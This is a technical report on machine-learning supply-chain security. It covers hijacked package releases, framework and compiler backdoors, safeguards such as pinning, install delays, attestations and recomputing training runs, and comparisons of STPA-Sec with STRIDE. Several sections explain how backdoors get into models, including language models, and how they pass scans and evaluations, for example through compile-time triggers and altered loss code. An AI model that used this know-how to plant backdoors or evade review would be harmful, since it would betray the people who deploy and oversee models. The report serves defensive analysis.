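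The defence proposed by You and colleagues takes the noise from a hardware device that generates random numbers from quantum effects, and with it similarity returned to normal levels. The device may help mainly because it bypasses the hijacked function. They accept that the operating system's own random numbers would also defeat a fixed seed. An attacker whose code runs in the same process could also replace the function that accepts the outside noise, but You and colleagues did not test this.

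The attack doesn't fit H-2, because the weights never change. It doesn't quite fit the fourth hazard suggested by the attack on LiteLLM's gateway either, because the approved model did produce the picture. H-4 in the table below is worded more broadly to cover both attacks: users receive output that the approved model would not produce from untampered inputs.

### Backdoors that appear after compilation

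Before putting a model into service, engineers often run it through a compiler, which turns it into faster code for a particular processor. The compiler merges and reorders calculations. For instance, it may replace "multiply by 0.1, add 0.3, subtract 0.1" with "multiply by 0.1, add 0.2", which slightly changes the rounding. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, found that the outputs of compiled and uncompiled models differed by a millionth or less, and that the models gave the same answers on 100 random test inputs.

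Chen and colleagues then built models that exploit those differences. Their attacker publishes a model for others to download and does not modify the compiler. The attacker splits the network near its start and finds a trigger that produces unusually high values at that point. The attacker then sets a threshold so that a triggered input's value falls just below it in the original model and just above it in the compiled version, and trains the rest of the network to give the chosen answer whenever a value crosses the threshold.

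The experiments covered six image models and three compilers, on an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. Before compilation, the backdoor trigger worked about as often as chance, and four backdoor detectors scored the models much like clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked 96.6% to 100% of the time. The attack also worked 99% of the time on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models.

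The compiled and uncompiled versions gave the same output on at least 99.9% of ordinary inputs. That comparison doesn't measure the accuracy lost to the attack. An honestly trained version of one model reached 93.0% accuracy, while the attacker's reached about 90.1%. Someone who downloads the attacker's model has no honestly trained version to compare it with.

The attacker can also make the backdoor work with only one combination of compiler and hardware. A model built for PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor gave the attacker's answer to 99.79% of triggered inputs there, and to about 11%, roughly the rate of chance, with every other combination. Reviewers who tested the model on a different type of machine from the one serving users would miss the backdoor. *The evaluation used for approval therefore needs to use the same compiled file and type of hardware that will serve users.*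 Some detectors would be hard to use on that file, because compilation typically removes the functions that compute gradients.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and, for 31 of them, found inputs on which compilation changed the answer. Probably nobody planted these changes. The researchers searched for inputs on which a model's two leading answers were almost tied, so that a tiny rounding difference could change which one came first.

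### The gap between experiments and incidents

Each experiment defeats a check that developers commonly rely on:

| Attack | Unsafe control action | Check that the attack can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Altered loss code | The framework applies an update computed from a loss that nobody approved [H-2] | Accuracy on ordinary test data |
| Malicious extension | The framework applies an enlarged update from a replayed image [H-2] | Searches of the dataset for poisoned examples |
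| Rigged random numbers in training | The framework starts or orders the training as the attacker chose [H-2] | Tests that the same seed gives the same output |
| Rigged noise in image generation | The model server generates an image from noise that the attacker chose [H-4] | The fingerprint of the model file |
| Crafted model and honest compiler | The model server serves a compiled version that behaves differently from the reviewed one [H-4] | Backdoor scans of the uncompiled model |

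All the attacks except the one on the compiler assume that the attacker's code already runs on the victim's machine. Real attackers have met that condition. The hijacked releases of PyTorch Lightning in April 2026 ran in the same process as the weights, which is all the access the loss attack needs. Researchers have shown that malicious code in training software can plant a backdoor in a model, but no published account of the incidents described earlier reports that the attackers did so.

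Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that real attacks on machine-learning frameworks had gone no further than compromising the operating system. The nearest case they mention, without details, involved an insider in 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. ByteDance said that year that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model, and that its commercial products were unaffected. The intern already had access to the company's systems, so the case shows that someone was willing to sabotage training, but not that a hijacked package has been used to do it.

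Money may be one reason for the gap. A thief can use or sell a stolen key within hours, but a backdoor pays only if the model is deployed, the attacker can send it inputs, and someone loses something as a result. A spy agency or a competitor might accept those conditions more readily than the criminals behind most of the incidents.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because these attacks barely change ordinary accuracy and the investigators of the known incidents were looking for theft. To find an altered update, a victim would have to rerun it on a clean copy of the framework and compare the results, which requires saved checkpoints, the exact order of the data and the random seeds. A team that kept only the final weights could not do this.

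It is also unclear how well the attacks would work on the largest models. These experiments put backdoors into image networks and older language models, all tiny by current standards. The *(A)iSpy* tests used a seven-billion-weight model, but hid settings in it rather than a harmful behaviour. Large training runs spread the work over thousands of processors and include later stages that might weaken a backdoor planted early, but an attacker who controls the software can wait until the last stage to plant it.

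## Safeguards tested against the known attacks

Hardly anyone has run controlled trials of the usual safeguards for machine-learning software. The next best test is to replay each known attack with the safeguard in place and see whether the unsafe control action would still have happened. This slightly overstates how well the safeguards work, because an attacker who met one might have tried another route.

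### Pinning by hash

A lock file can restrict the installer to files that the team has already chosen, identified by their contents. It lists every package, including transitive dependencies, with an exact version and the hash of each archive, and the installer rejects any download whose hash doesn't match. PyPI's staff warn that `pip freeze`, which lists installed packages, does not produce a lock file because it records only names and versions. Pinning versions alone would still have stopped most of the hijacks, since the attackers published under new version numbers. It would not help when two indexes offer the same version of a package, because pip accepts either file.

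The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM came close to a natural trial of dependency pinning. The company distributed its proxy both as a Python package and as a Docker image, and had pinned the dependencies inside the image. LiteLLM reports that the attack did not affect the image's users. In the October attack, the attacker ran the pipeline that builds the images, so pinning the dependencies no longer protected users. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, four image labels led to the malware: `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. The maintainers routinely move the last three from one image to the next. A user who had specified an older image by its digest, a hash of the whole image, would have kept that image.

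A lock file can also pin a malicious version. A team that refreshed its lock file at noon on 21 October would have recorded the malicious package's hash, and every machine would then have installed the malware and passed the hash check. Pinning replaces thousands of automatic version choices with a few deliberate ones, but someone can still make those while a malicious release is available. Release pipelines need pinning too. PyPI's staff advise projects to identify workflow tools by commit hash, because a tag, the usual label for a version, can be moved to different code.

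PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version suggests how many users had not pinned it. Libraries rarely pin it either. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* reports that FutureSearch, whose researchers found the March malware, counted 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the compromised versions. DSPy, a library for building language-model programs, accepted any version from 1.64.0 upwards. Libraries avoid exact pins partly because two libraries that required different versions of LiteLLM could not share an environment, so the application that installs them both should pin the version instead.

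Users may have become more careful after March. The malicious versions drew about 780 downloads a minute in March and about 470 a minute in October. The two counts come from different organisations and cover different hours of the day, so the drop is only weak evidence of this.

### Waiting before installing

A second rule is that *the installer must not install a release until outsiders have had time to examine it.* PyPI's staff call this a dependency cooldown and use three days as their example. The installer checks each release's upload time and ignores any release that is too recent. The installer uv accepts a relative delay such as "three days". Version 26.0 of pip accepts a fixed date, and its developers planned a relative delay for version 26.1 in April 2026. PyPI's staff recommend configuring the delay for the whole machine so that nobody has to remember it for each installation.

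If a malicious release stays online for a time T and the installer waits for a time W, the wait blocks the release completely when W is at least T. Otherwise users can still install it during the last T − W. The known attacks give these results:

| Attack | Time on PyPI | 2-hour wait | 1-day wait | 3-day wait | 7-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
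| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Leaves 32 min | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | Leaves 1 h 42 min | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | More than 12 h | Leaves most of it | Probably blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | Leaves almost 5 days | Leaves 4 days | Leaves 2 days | Blocks it |

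A one-day wait would have stopped all the hijacked releases in the table, with a small doubt about Ultralytics. It would have done much less against torchtriton, which stayed up over the Christmas holidays, when few people were looking. The people at risk from torchtriton were also the least likely to wait, because they had installed a nightly build to get the latest code and a seven-day rule would have kept them a week behind.

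The rule also covers only package installers, so it would not have delayed the October Docker images, which stayed on Docker Hub for more than two and a half hours.

Waiting before installing a new release helps only if someone detects the malicious package in the meantime. In the October attack, a security researcher reported the release 26 minutes after upload, and PyPI then quarantined it. In March, the first report took 79 minutes, and the malware drew attention partly because a bug in it crashed machines. If every user had waited three days, no user's machine would have crashed that morning, and the warning would have had to come from people who inspect new uploads professionally.

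PyPI works with outside researchers who scan packages and report malware through a priority channel, and reports from trusted researchers can trigger an automatic quarantine. Such a quarantine stopped the telnyx attack 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report. These researchers look for signs of credential theft, hidden downloads and similar behavior. A package that only altered a training loss would show few of these signs, and the malware scanners that Rahaman and colleagues ran on their malicious extension found nothing. Such a package could go unreported throughout a seven-day wait, so the delay is strong protection against the kind of credential theft seen so far but much weaker protection for the weights.

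### When the patch arrives too late

Waiting also delays security fixes. A longer wait lowers the risk of installing a release too early but raises the risk of not installing a corrected one in time, both listed in the table of unsafe control actions.

The size of the problem depends on when the fixed version comes out. Suppose the maintainers upload it some days before they disclose the flaw, and attackers start exploiting the flaw 36 hours after disclosure, as they did with the SQL injection in LiteLLM's gateway. A team that waits W days after upload is then exposed for W − (lead + 1.5) days, if that number is positive:

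| Fix uploaded | 1-day wait | 3-day wait | 7-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of disclosure | Not exposed | 1.5 days | 5.5 days |
| 3 days before | Not exposed | Not exposed | 2.5 days |
| 6 days before | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

LiteLLM released the fix for that flaw before the advisory, but users get less of a head start if attackers can work out the flaw from the fix. When it announced a private registry after the October attack, LiteLLM argued that a public patch can now immediately show attackers using AI agents how to exploit a flaw. If so, the 36 hours may start when the fix is uploaded, and the first row applies regardless of the advisory's date.

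Both dangers arose in the week of the October attack. LiteLLM advised users of the public version to stay on 1.106.2 or earlier, while it sent business customers a private release that fixed a vulnerability due for disclosure on 27 October. If the public fix appeared that day, a seven-day rule would have delayed its installation until 3 November.

Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose dependency updates, do not apply the cooldown to security updates. A malicious release could therefore skip the cooldown if it were presented as a security fix. An attacker with only a stolen PyPI token cannot publish an advisory in the project's name on GitHub, but the October attacker, who had the owner's GitHub access, probably could have. It would be safer to exempt only fixes for vulnerabilities listed in a database whose editors check each entry, though the checks would add some delay.

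The right wait before installing an update also depends on what the machine does, so a single company-wide wait is a poor fit. A gateway that answers requests from the internet needs fixes within a day or so. A training cluster that accepts no outside connections can usually wait a week, because outsiders have few ways to reach a flaw in its libraries.

### Private mirrors

A company can also choose releases for everybody by requiring installers to fetch packages only from a server that adds a release after a responsible person has approved it. The server is usually a mirror, which holds copies of public packages alongside the company's own.

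Many mirrors don't meet this constraint, because they fetch any package they lack from PyPI on request. Brabban's test used one of these. Such a mirror determines which index a package comes from, and would have stopped the torchtriton attack if the company already held a copy under that name. It would not have stopped the October release, because the first request after 11:39 UTC would have fetched the malware. It could even have prolonged that attack, because a mirror that keeps its copies can go on supplying a file after PyPI has removed it. A mirror that applies the waiting rule before it admits anything avoids both problems and gives the company a single place to delete a bad file.

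Customers of LiteLLM's private enterprise registry received no malicious version in October, because the attacker published it to the public registries. LiteLLM now plans to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. This lengthens the lead in the table above for those who have access. Users of the public version get the fix later and depend on nobody leaking it before then.

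### Publishing credentials and isolated builds

The safeguards so far are for the company that installs the software. The software's maintainers can protect the publishing process by ensuring that no credential that can publish a release remains valid after that release. Trusted Publishing, which gives a pipeline a short-lived token for each release, meets this requirement if the project also revokes its old tokens. Together, these two measures would have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM, in which the thieves used a copied upload token, and the second round of malicious Ultralytics releases, which depended on a token left over from the earlier publishing setup. Trusted Publishing did not stop the first Ultralytics round, because the attacker had tampered with the files that the genuine pipeline used.

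Mozilla.ai, which develops a rival to LiteLLM called any-llm, made a stronger claim for Trusted Publishing. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) states that none of any-llm's maintainers holds an upload token, and concludes that an attacker who takes over a developer's account cannot publish a malicious package. An attack in October showed that this is not true in general. LiteLLM used Trusted Publishing, and the attacker used developers' accounts to make its pipeline publish. Maintainers no longer hold a token under this method, but they still control the pipeline, and so does an attacker who takes over their accounts.

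The companion constraint is that *no step in a build pipeline may read a credential or alter a file that belongs to another step unless it needs to.* After March, Dholakia and Jaffer set out a plan for LiteLLM to run its unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, so that a compromised scanner would find no upload token to steal. Isolation would also have stopped the attacker who poisoned Ultralytics' cache, and the researchers who waited on PyTorch's test machines for a job with better credentials.

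By October LiteLLM had made most of the changes that this literature recommends. Each of them closed a real route, and the owner's token opened another:

| Change after March | Attack it prevents | What the October attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments for tests, scans and publishing | A scanner steals the upload token | Wrote new workflows that sent out the pipelines' secrets |
| Trusted Publishing | A thief uploads with a copied token | Made the approved pipeline upload |
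| A separate repository for releases | An attacker in the main repository reaches the release credentials | Used a token that covered every repository |
| Signed Docker images | Somebody passes off an image built elsewhere | Had the pipeline sign the malicious images |
| Fixed tags for released images | Somebody replaces an image after publication | Published a new version, to which `latest` then pointed |

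LiteLLM's changes protected the release pipeline from its components and from outsiders, but none of them constrained whoever administered the GitHub organisation. The organisation's owner could remove even the requirement for the approval device in the office. It would be better to keep the power to change release rules out of everyday accounts, for instance by reserving it for an administrator account whose hardware key stays in a safe.

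### What an attestation would have shown

Attestations, the signed records of how a package was built and published, should also let an installer refuse any release without valid evidence that it came from the project's own repository and workflow. PyPI's staff claim only that users can notice when a release did not come through the project's usual workflow, and that such a release is likely to draw more scrutiny.

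The rule works for the second round of Ultralytics releases, which lacked the attestations that earlier releases had, but not for the first, whose attestations were genuine. It could not have applied to LiteLLM in March, because LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only afterwards, and until then a missing attestation would have looked normal.

Nobody appears to have published a check of the October package's attestation on PyPI. Cornelißen writes that the signature and origin looked correct, since LiteLLM's real pipeline had built and signed the package. A verifier would therefore most probably have seen a valid record naming LiteLLM's own release repository and workflow. That record would have been true, because the attacker had changed only the address from which the workflow fetched its source. The Docker signatures had the same weakness. LiteLLM had introduced them so that users could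 "independently verify they came from us", and the malicious images did come from LiteLLM. LiteLLM later moved to signing without a stored key, which removes a secret that attackers could steal, but an attacker who runs the pipeline would still get a valid signature.

Build provenance is a fuller record that might have exposed the switch. It can list the source code that went into a package, so a program comparing that entry with `BerriAI/litellm` would have rejected `Berri-AI/litellm`, even if a person missed the hyphen. This works only if the build tool records the address it actually fetched from and the verifier already knows the right one. LiteLLM had listed build provenance among its next steps in the spring.

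Another check does not depend on the pipeline. Singh describes how SafeDep, a security company, compared every file in the October source package with LiteLLM's public history. All but five files matched a commit made that morning. Four of the five had gained a harmless line that genuine releases also contained. The fifth had one new line, found in no public commit, that told the build tool to add a folder called `cook` to the installed package. The attacker had left the folder out of the source package, but its three files appeared in the installable version's file list.

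The comparison cannot simply require an exact match. The official tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to an earlier commit whose settings gave the version as 1.108.0, and the extra line in the four files would have set off alarms on honest releases. The check has to allow for the differences that are normal for each project. This can be done. After March, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier releases with their commits and found that all matched. Running the same comparison routinely would satisfy a stronger constraint: *before installers accept a release, a process outside its pipeline must compare it with the public source.* A waiting period would allow time for the comparison.

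Comparing a package with its public source would not catch malicious code that an attacker had put in the source itself, because the two would match. In the XZ Utils attack, some of the malicious code was in the public source.

### Official guidance

The main official documents recommend most of these safeguards, and the documents described here were published before the 2026 attacks. In Special Publication 800-204D (2024), which covers release pipelines, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to build in isolated environments, produce signed evidence about each build and check that evidence before deployment.

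Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an OpenSSF project, grades the security of software builds. Level 1 requires a provenance record, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires that builds can't influence each other and that the steps a project writes can't reach the signing key. This rules out one build poisoning another's cache, so level 3 covers the attack behind the first malicious Ultralytics releases. A level 3 build could still compile a stranger's repository. SLSA therefore also tells users to check that the source address is the one they expect, which was the step that mattered in October.

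OpenSSF also offers Scorecard, which rates practices such as pinning dependencies and protecting branches, and Allstar, which monitors for repository settings that break an organisation's policy. LiteLLM added both to its GitHub organisation after March. A good score shows that protections existed when the tool ran. In the October attack, nobody acted in time on the signs that the attacker was overriding the protections, so another warning would probably have helped only if it had also stopped the release pipeline.

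Two documents deal specifically with AI. NIST's Special Publication 800-218A (2024), on generative AI, recommends that developers protect training data and weights from unauthorised changes and track a model's provenance, including the libraries, frameworks and pipelines used to build it. The *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and international partners, recommends that developers monitor their suppliers and have an alternative ready for critical systems. A record of which framework built each model lets a team find the affected models after a compromise, but it does not show whether the framework was safe to use.

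### Outgoing traffic

If malware reaches a training machine, network limits can still keep it from sending out secrets by blocking every destination the job doesn't need. Installing packages requires access to a package index, but training usually doesn't. A team can therefore install packages on one machine, copy the finished environment to the cluster, and let the cluster reach only its storage, scheduler and experiment tracker.

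Limiting outbound connections to a list of permitted destinations would have worked well in October. The malware sent stolen data to `www.litellm.dev`, a lookalike domain registered on 13 October, eight days before the release, so a list of known malicious domains would probably not have contained it. The destination in March, `models.litellm.cloud`, also imitated the company. Someone reading a log might have missed either name, but a list of permitted destinations doesn't depend on how convincing a name looks. The blocked request would also have alerted the owner to an attempted connection to an unapproved destination.

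This matters more than recording the traffic to examine later. Torchtriton's victims could decode a recording of their own traffic, but the October malware encrypted the stolen data so that only the attacker could decrypt it. Even with a complete recording, a victim could not tell what had been stolen.

A simple list of permitted sites does not block two kinds of traffic. The torchtriton program used DNS lookups, which bypass a web filter, so the machine's name server must also refuse unknown domains. The October back door read its control server's address from a file on GitHub every hour, and the second Ray campaign fetched instructions from GitLab and GitHub. Teams often permit those sites because they keep their own code there. The list would still have stopped the October back door from downloading its program, which was on a different server. If GitHub is permitted, the list would not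 stop an attacker who both sent and received data through it.

Limits on traffic also don't protect the gateways that the attackers valued most, because those gateways must contact many model providers to work. Nor do the limits catch a secret hidden in a finished model.

### Credentials on training machines

A training job may hold only the credentials it needs, and only while it runs, so that it can't leak any others. The same rule would have kept the owner's token out of LiteLLM's experimental agent platform.

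Short credential lifetimes protect teams that respond quickly. According to Martin's report on the October victims, Wiz saw the attacker trying stolen Amazon credentials at around 16:10 UTC, almost two hours after the last malicious image was removed. One-hour credentials copied while the release was still available would have expired by then. But the back door ran the credential thief again every hour, as did every new Python process, so the attacker would have received fresh credentials from any machine that nobody had cleaned.

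Restricting one job's keys helps little if other jobs share the machine. The October malware read the environment variables of every process it had permission to read. It also requested the machine's cloud credentials from the provider's metadata service. That service's address is reachable only from the machine itself, so the request would not have passed through a filter at the edge of the network. Teams therefore need to run each job under its own account or on its own machine, and to restrict which processes on each machine can contact the metadata service.

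A model gateway needs its keys to work, but its owner can set a spending limit on each key and restrict it to the models in use. These limits would cut the profit for criminals who run models at other people's expense.

### Recomputing part of a training run

None of the safeguards above shows whether a model came out as its owner intended. An earlier constraint requires that, before a model enters service, a process the training software cannot alter must check that the model's weights follow from the approved code, data and settings. The process starts from a saved checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next checkpoint with an independently obtained copy of the framework, and compares the results.

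How much of a training run a checker must repeat to detect tampering depends on how the attacker spread the altered steps. A run of 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 has 100 segments. In the experiments by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the malicious loss code could be limited to a tenth of the batches. At that rate, every segment would contain about 100 altered steps, and repeating one segment, or 1% of the run, should expose the attack. If the attacker alters only one segment, a checker that repeats ten at random has a 10% chance of choosing it, and must repeat 90 for a 90% chance.

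The checker should always repeat the last segments, since an attacker may wait until the end of the run. It should choose the other segments to repeat randomly after the run has finished, because if the choice were revealed beforehand, malicious code could avoid tampering with those segments.

The numbers hold only if the checker can recognise an altered result. An attacker whose changes stayed within the normal variation of parallel hardware would escape detection no matter how many segments the checker repeated. Storing the checkpoints of a large model also takes a great deal of space. Rahaman and colleagues proposed a check of this kind but did not run it, and none of the known incidents tested it.

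## How well STPA-Sec finds such attacks

There is little direct evidence that STPA-Sec finds more weaknesses than other methods, and apparently none from training infrastructure. Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that scientific evaluations of the tools based on her accident model, and comparisons with traditional tools, "are beginning". The most relevant trial so far is a wargame about drones.

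### The drone wargame

Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe an exercise at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The system in the exercise is a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. One person supervises the swarm through an AI agent, and a computer-vision model picks out intruders.

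The defending team used ordinary STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections, and the attacking team used a modified form. The attackers began with the losses they wanted to cause and, without knowing the design, inferred what any such system would have to do, such as plan a mission, avoid obstacles and recognise what to report. All five functions they inferred existed in the defenders' system. Both teams listed the same four losses, although the defenders put loss of life first and the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. The defenders overlooked one hazard on the attackers' list, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

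The attackers devised 21 attacks. Twenty of them (95%) were relevant, the defenders had not anticipated 11 (52%), and 10 (48%) succeeded at least in part. Three attacks aimed at the same unsafe control action, in which a drone raises no alert although an unidentified person is present:

- Intruders disguise themselves as friendly troops. This failed, because the defenders had planned identification tags for their own side.
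- Intruders wear printed patterns that confuse the vision model. The defenders had considered countermeasures, but only a practical test could show whether they would work.
- Intruders create ambiguous signals elsewhere, and the drone leaves its route to investigate. The defenders had no protection, and the attack succeeded.

In the last case every component does its job, and STPA's developers designed it to expose that kind of weakness. In the exercise, one team anticipated slightly under half of the attacks devised by people who reasoned in the same way. That result is weaker than Walsh and colleagues' conclusion that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. Nobody in the exercise used another method, so a team with a different checklist, or none, might have done better or worse.

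Two teams using the same method may also miss the same attacks. None of the attacks that Walsh and colleagues name goes through the software used to build the drones. The control diagram began with a finished vision model and left out the people who trained it and the packages they installed, so the game would not have covered an attacker who hijacked one of those packages.

The wargame tested a system in use, and its percentages may not carry over to a training pipeline. Its attackers had to guess at the design, whereas attackers of open-source pipelines can often read the configuration. An intruder the drones miss will probably also be noticed sooner than an altered model.

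### One release pipeline, two methods

Analysts using STRIDE diagram how data moves through a system and check its elements for six types of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) explains that they use a table to look up which types to consider for each kind of element.

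*Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* applies this to a typical release pipeline. It lists 14 numbered threats and matches each with the assets at risk, the people who might be responsible and recommended controls. The table below compares these threats, and the unsafe control actions in the earlier table, with the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM.

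| Step in the attack | STRIDE analysis | Table of unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked key stays valid | Secrets in code; scan for them and replace them | No entry |
| The attacker uses the owner's token on GitHub | Stolen credentials; limit each account's permissions | No entry |
| New workflows send out the pipelines' secrets | Secrets leaked by commands in a pipeline job | No entry |
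| The attacker changes the source address | Tampering with pipeline settings; protect branches | Pipeline publishes a build that differs from the reviewed source |
| One attacker approves the release with two tokens | Unauthorised start of a deployment; require approvals | Pipeline publishes before the maintainers finish their review |
| LiteLLM loosens its approval rule | No entry | No entry |
| Users' machines install the release at once | Malicious packages from public registries | Installer installs a release before outsiders have examined it |

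The STRIDE analysis did better as a list of threats, with entries for six of the seven steps, while the control table has entries for three. The comparison is rough because the control table covers five tools with one action each, while the STRIDE analysis covers only a pipeline. It also favours STPA-Sec, because the STRIDE analysis appeared the year before the attack and the control table came after it.

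The control view contributes more at the next stage. For the changed source address and the false approvals, the STRIDE analysis recommends protected branches and required approvals. LiteLLM had both, and the attacker got past them. An analyst who follows STPA-Sec to its last step has to explain how the pipeline could treat a release as approved when it was not, which leads to the weakness that the approval system counts accounts as people. A skilled STRIDE analyst could reach the same point by treating the approval system as an element that someone might spoof, but the published analysis stops at recommending the controls.

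The step missing from both lists is loosening the approval rule. An STPA-Sec analyst could include it, but only if they thought to put the people who set the rule in the control structure diagram.

*Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* states that its controls effectively address the main threats but acknowledges that they need empirical testing. STRIDE's categories can also overlap. The paper classifies the Codecov attack as spoofing, but it describes a modified script that sent out secrets, which fits tampering and information disclosure equally well.

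### Comparisons between methods

The best-controlled comparison is more than ten years old and concerns safety. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner trained 21 students in STPA and two established techniques, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis. In the first, analysts work back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, and in the second, they examine how each component could fail. Three groups of seven analysed a train-door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-warning system, and each group used a different technique on each system.

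| Technique | Share of safety requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | 32.6% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", but the three averages add up to 100%. That would happen if they divided the length of each group's list by the combined length of all three lists without removing duplicates, or if no two techniques turned up the same requirement, which is hard to believe. The figures therefore show that the STPA groups wrote longer lists, but are weak evidence of what share of the real requirements they found. The STPA groups used nearly all of the 120 minutes allowed, so they might have listed more with extra time. The comparison is based on nine group reports, and none of the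 systems had an attacker.

Other evidence also favours STPA for safety. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, states in a document on digital systems that STPA can be more effective than traditional techniques for hazards with systemic causes, and cites research independent of the method's developers.

The evidence is thinner for security. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security* (2024) reviews empirical studies of threat analysis. These studies compared versions of STRIDE with each other and attack trees with misuse cases, but the review includes no study of STPA-Sec. STRIDE does not have a strong record either. *Advanced Security Threat Modelling for Blockchain-Based FinTech Applications* (2023) cites research in which STRIDE gave fairly few false alarms but missed a fair number of threats.

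The evidence on STPA-Sec consists of a few case studies, each with the same people applying every method being compared. Yu and colleagues summarise one that analysed wireless software updates for cars, a process similar to a release pipeline. It found more hazards with STPA-Sec than with CHASSIS, a method that works through possible misuses of a system, but CHASSIS was better suited to tracking information through its life cycle.

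In *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*, Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022) applied the three methods to a ship's controls (CORAS uses diagrams of how threats spread). They criticise STPA-Sec for lacking a threat model. Several entries in the STPA-Sec analysis record that a hacker has compromised the engine controller, but not how. They found STRIDE good at listing threats but dependent on the session leader's experience, and they recommend using its threats as input to STPA-Sec.

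### Stolen secrets and the data-flow extension

Sahay and colleagues also found that STPA-Sec's causal factors leave out confidentiality. This hardly mattered for the ship they studied, because they rated information disclosure a low risk for every component they examined. But in training infrastructure, stolen credentials have been a main harm, and three of the four steps missing from the control table above involve a leaked or stolen secret.

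The data-flow extension by Yu and colleagues addresses this gap. It replaces commands and feedback with functions that take inputs and produce outputs. The analyst considers whether each function might fail to run, run too late, use bad inputs or a bad algorithm, or leak data. In their Bluetooth-key comparison, the data-flow analysis matched every scenario from STPA-Sec and found others, including an attacker who uses up the processor so that a function misses its deadline. They did both analyses themselves and acknowledge that this may have influenced the outcome.

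Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis*, used the same technique on the part of a vehicle that receives software updates, and identified 17 insecure behaviours and 23 scenarios that could lead to them. An analyst applying the technique to LiteLLM's pipeline before March 2026 would have been prompted to consider whether the function "scan the code" could leak data. It could, because the scanner had access to the upload token.

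The extension is weaker at finding attacks that misuse authority. Many of the vehicle scenarios depend on data that is unauthenticated or modified in transit. LiteLLM's October release came from the genuine pipeline, so it was authenticated and had not been modified in transit when it reached users. Analyzing that pipeline would require the data-flow diagram to trace the secrets and the control diagram to establish who could order a release.

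### Analysts and effort

Two teams can analyse the same pipeline and draw different control structures. Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a security analysis complete and that its results normally depend on what the analyst knows. Guide words reduce this dependence but don't remove it. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) described earlier use of STPA as ad hoc because it lacked a formal structure. The 2018 *STPA Handbook*, which Thomas co-wrote, laid out the procedure in detail.

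Teams still apply STPA-Sec differently. Sahay and colleagues list 17 unsafe control actions for the single command that starts a ballast pump. Some of these differ only in whether a person, a fault or a hacker compromised the controller. Under the handbook's method, these distinctions are causes, which belong in the last step, so a team that followed it closely would have counted fewer. The number of unsafe control actions is therefore a poor measure of an analysis's quality.

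Another remedy is to bring in more people. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) adds to STPA-Sec a "War Room" session that collects stakeholders' views. At LiteLLM, the engineers who had cleaned up after the leak were the most likely to mention the unrevoked master key. An outside analyst with a diagram of the release pipeline would probably not have known that the experimental platform existed.

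A more detailed analysis takes more work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) numbers its control actions up to at least 24, reports several unsafe versions of each, and follows four of them further as illustrations. At the ship study's rate of 17 entries per command, 24 commands would give 408 entries before analysts wrote any scenarios. Analysts can keep the work manageable by starting with a few broad controllers and adding detail where a loss would be worst. The control table for training tools has only 19 entries for that reason, and it missed more than half of the October attack.

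Language models can do some of the listing. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) tested three ways of dividing an STPA of an automatic emergency brake between ChatGPT and human experts. Models have improved a lot since then, so most of the remaining work is judging the entries.

### Hindsight and a blind test

Once an attack is public, an analyst can nearly always describe it as an unsafe control action, because "the controller provides the action when it should not" fits almost anything. The incidents classified this way since 2022 are therefore no evidence that STPA-Sec would have predicted them. Other methods have the same problem. *Closing the Chain* (2025) maps 106 reports on three attacks, SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils, to 73 tasks in ten security frameworks, and ranks role-based access control, system monitoring and boundary protection highest. That ranking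 reflects what would have helped against those three attacks and may not hold for the next one.

Recasting an incident is more useful when it produces a constraint that can be tested against later attacks. For example, the installer's first constraint, about evidence of approval, would have worked against the March attack on LiteLLM but not against the October attack.

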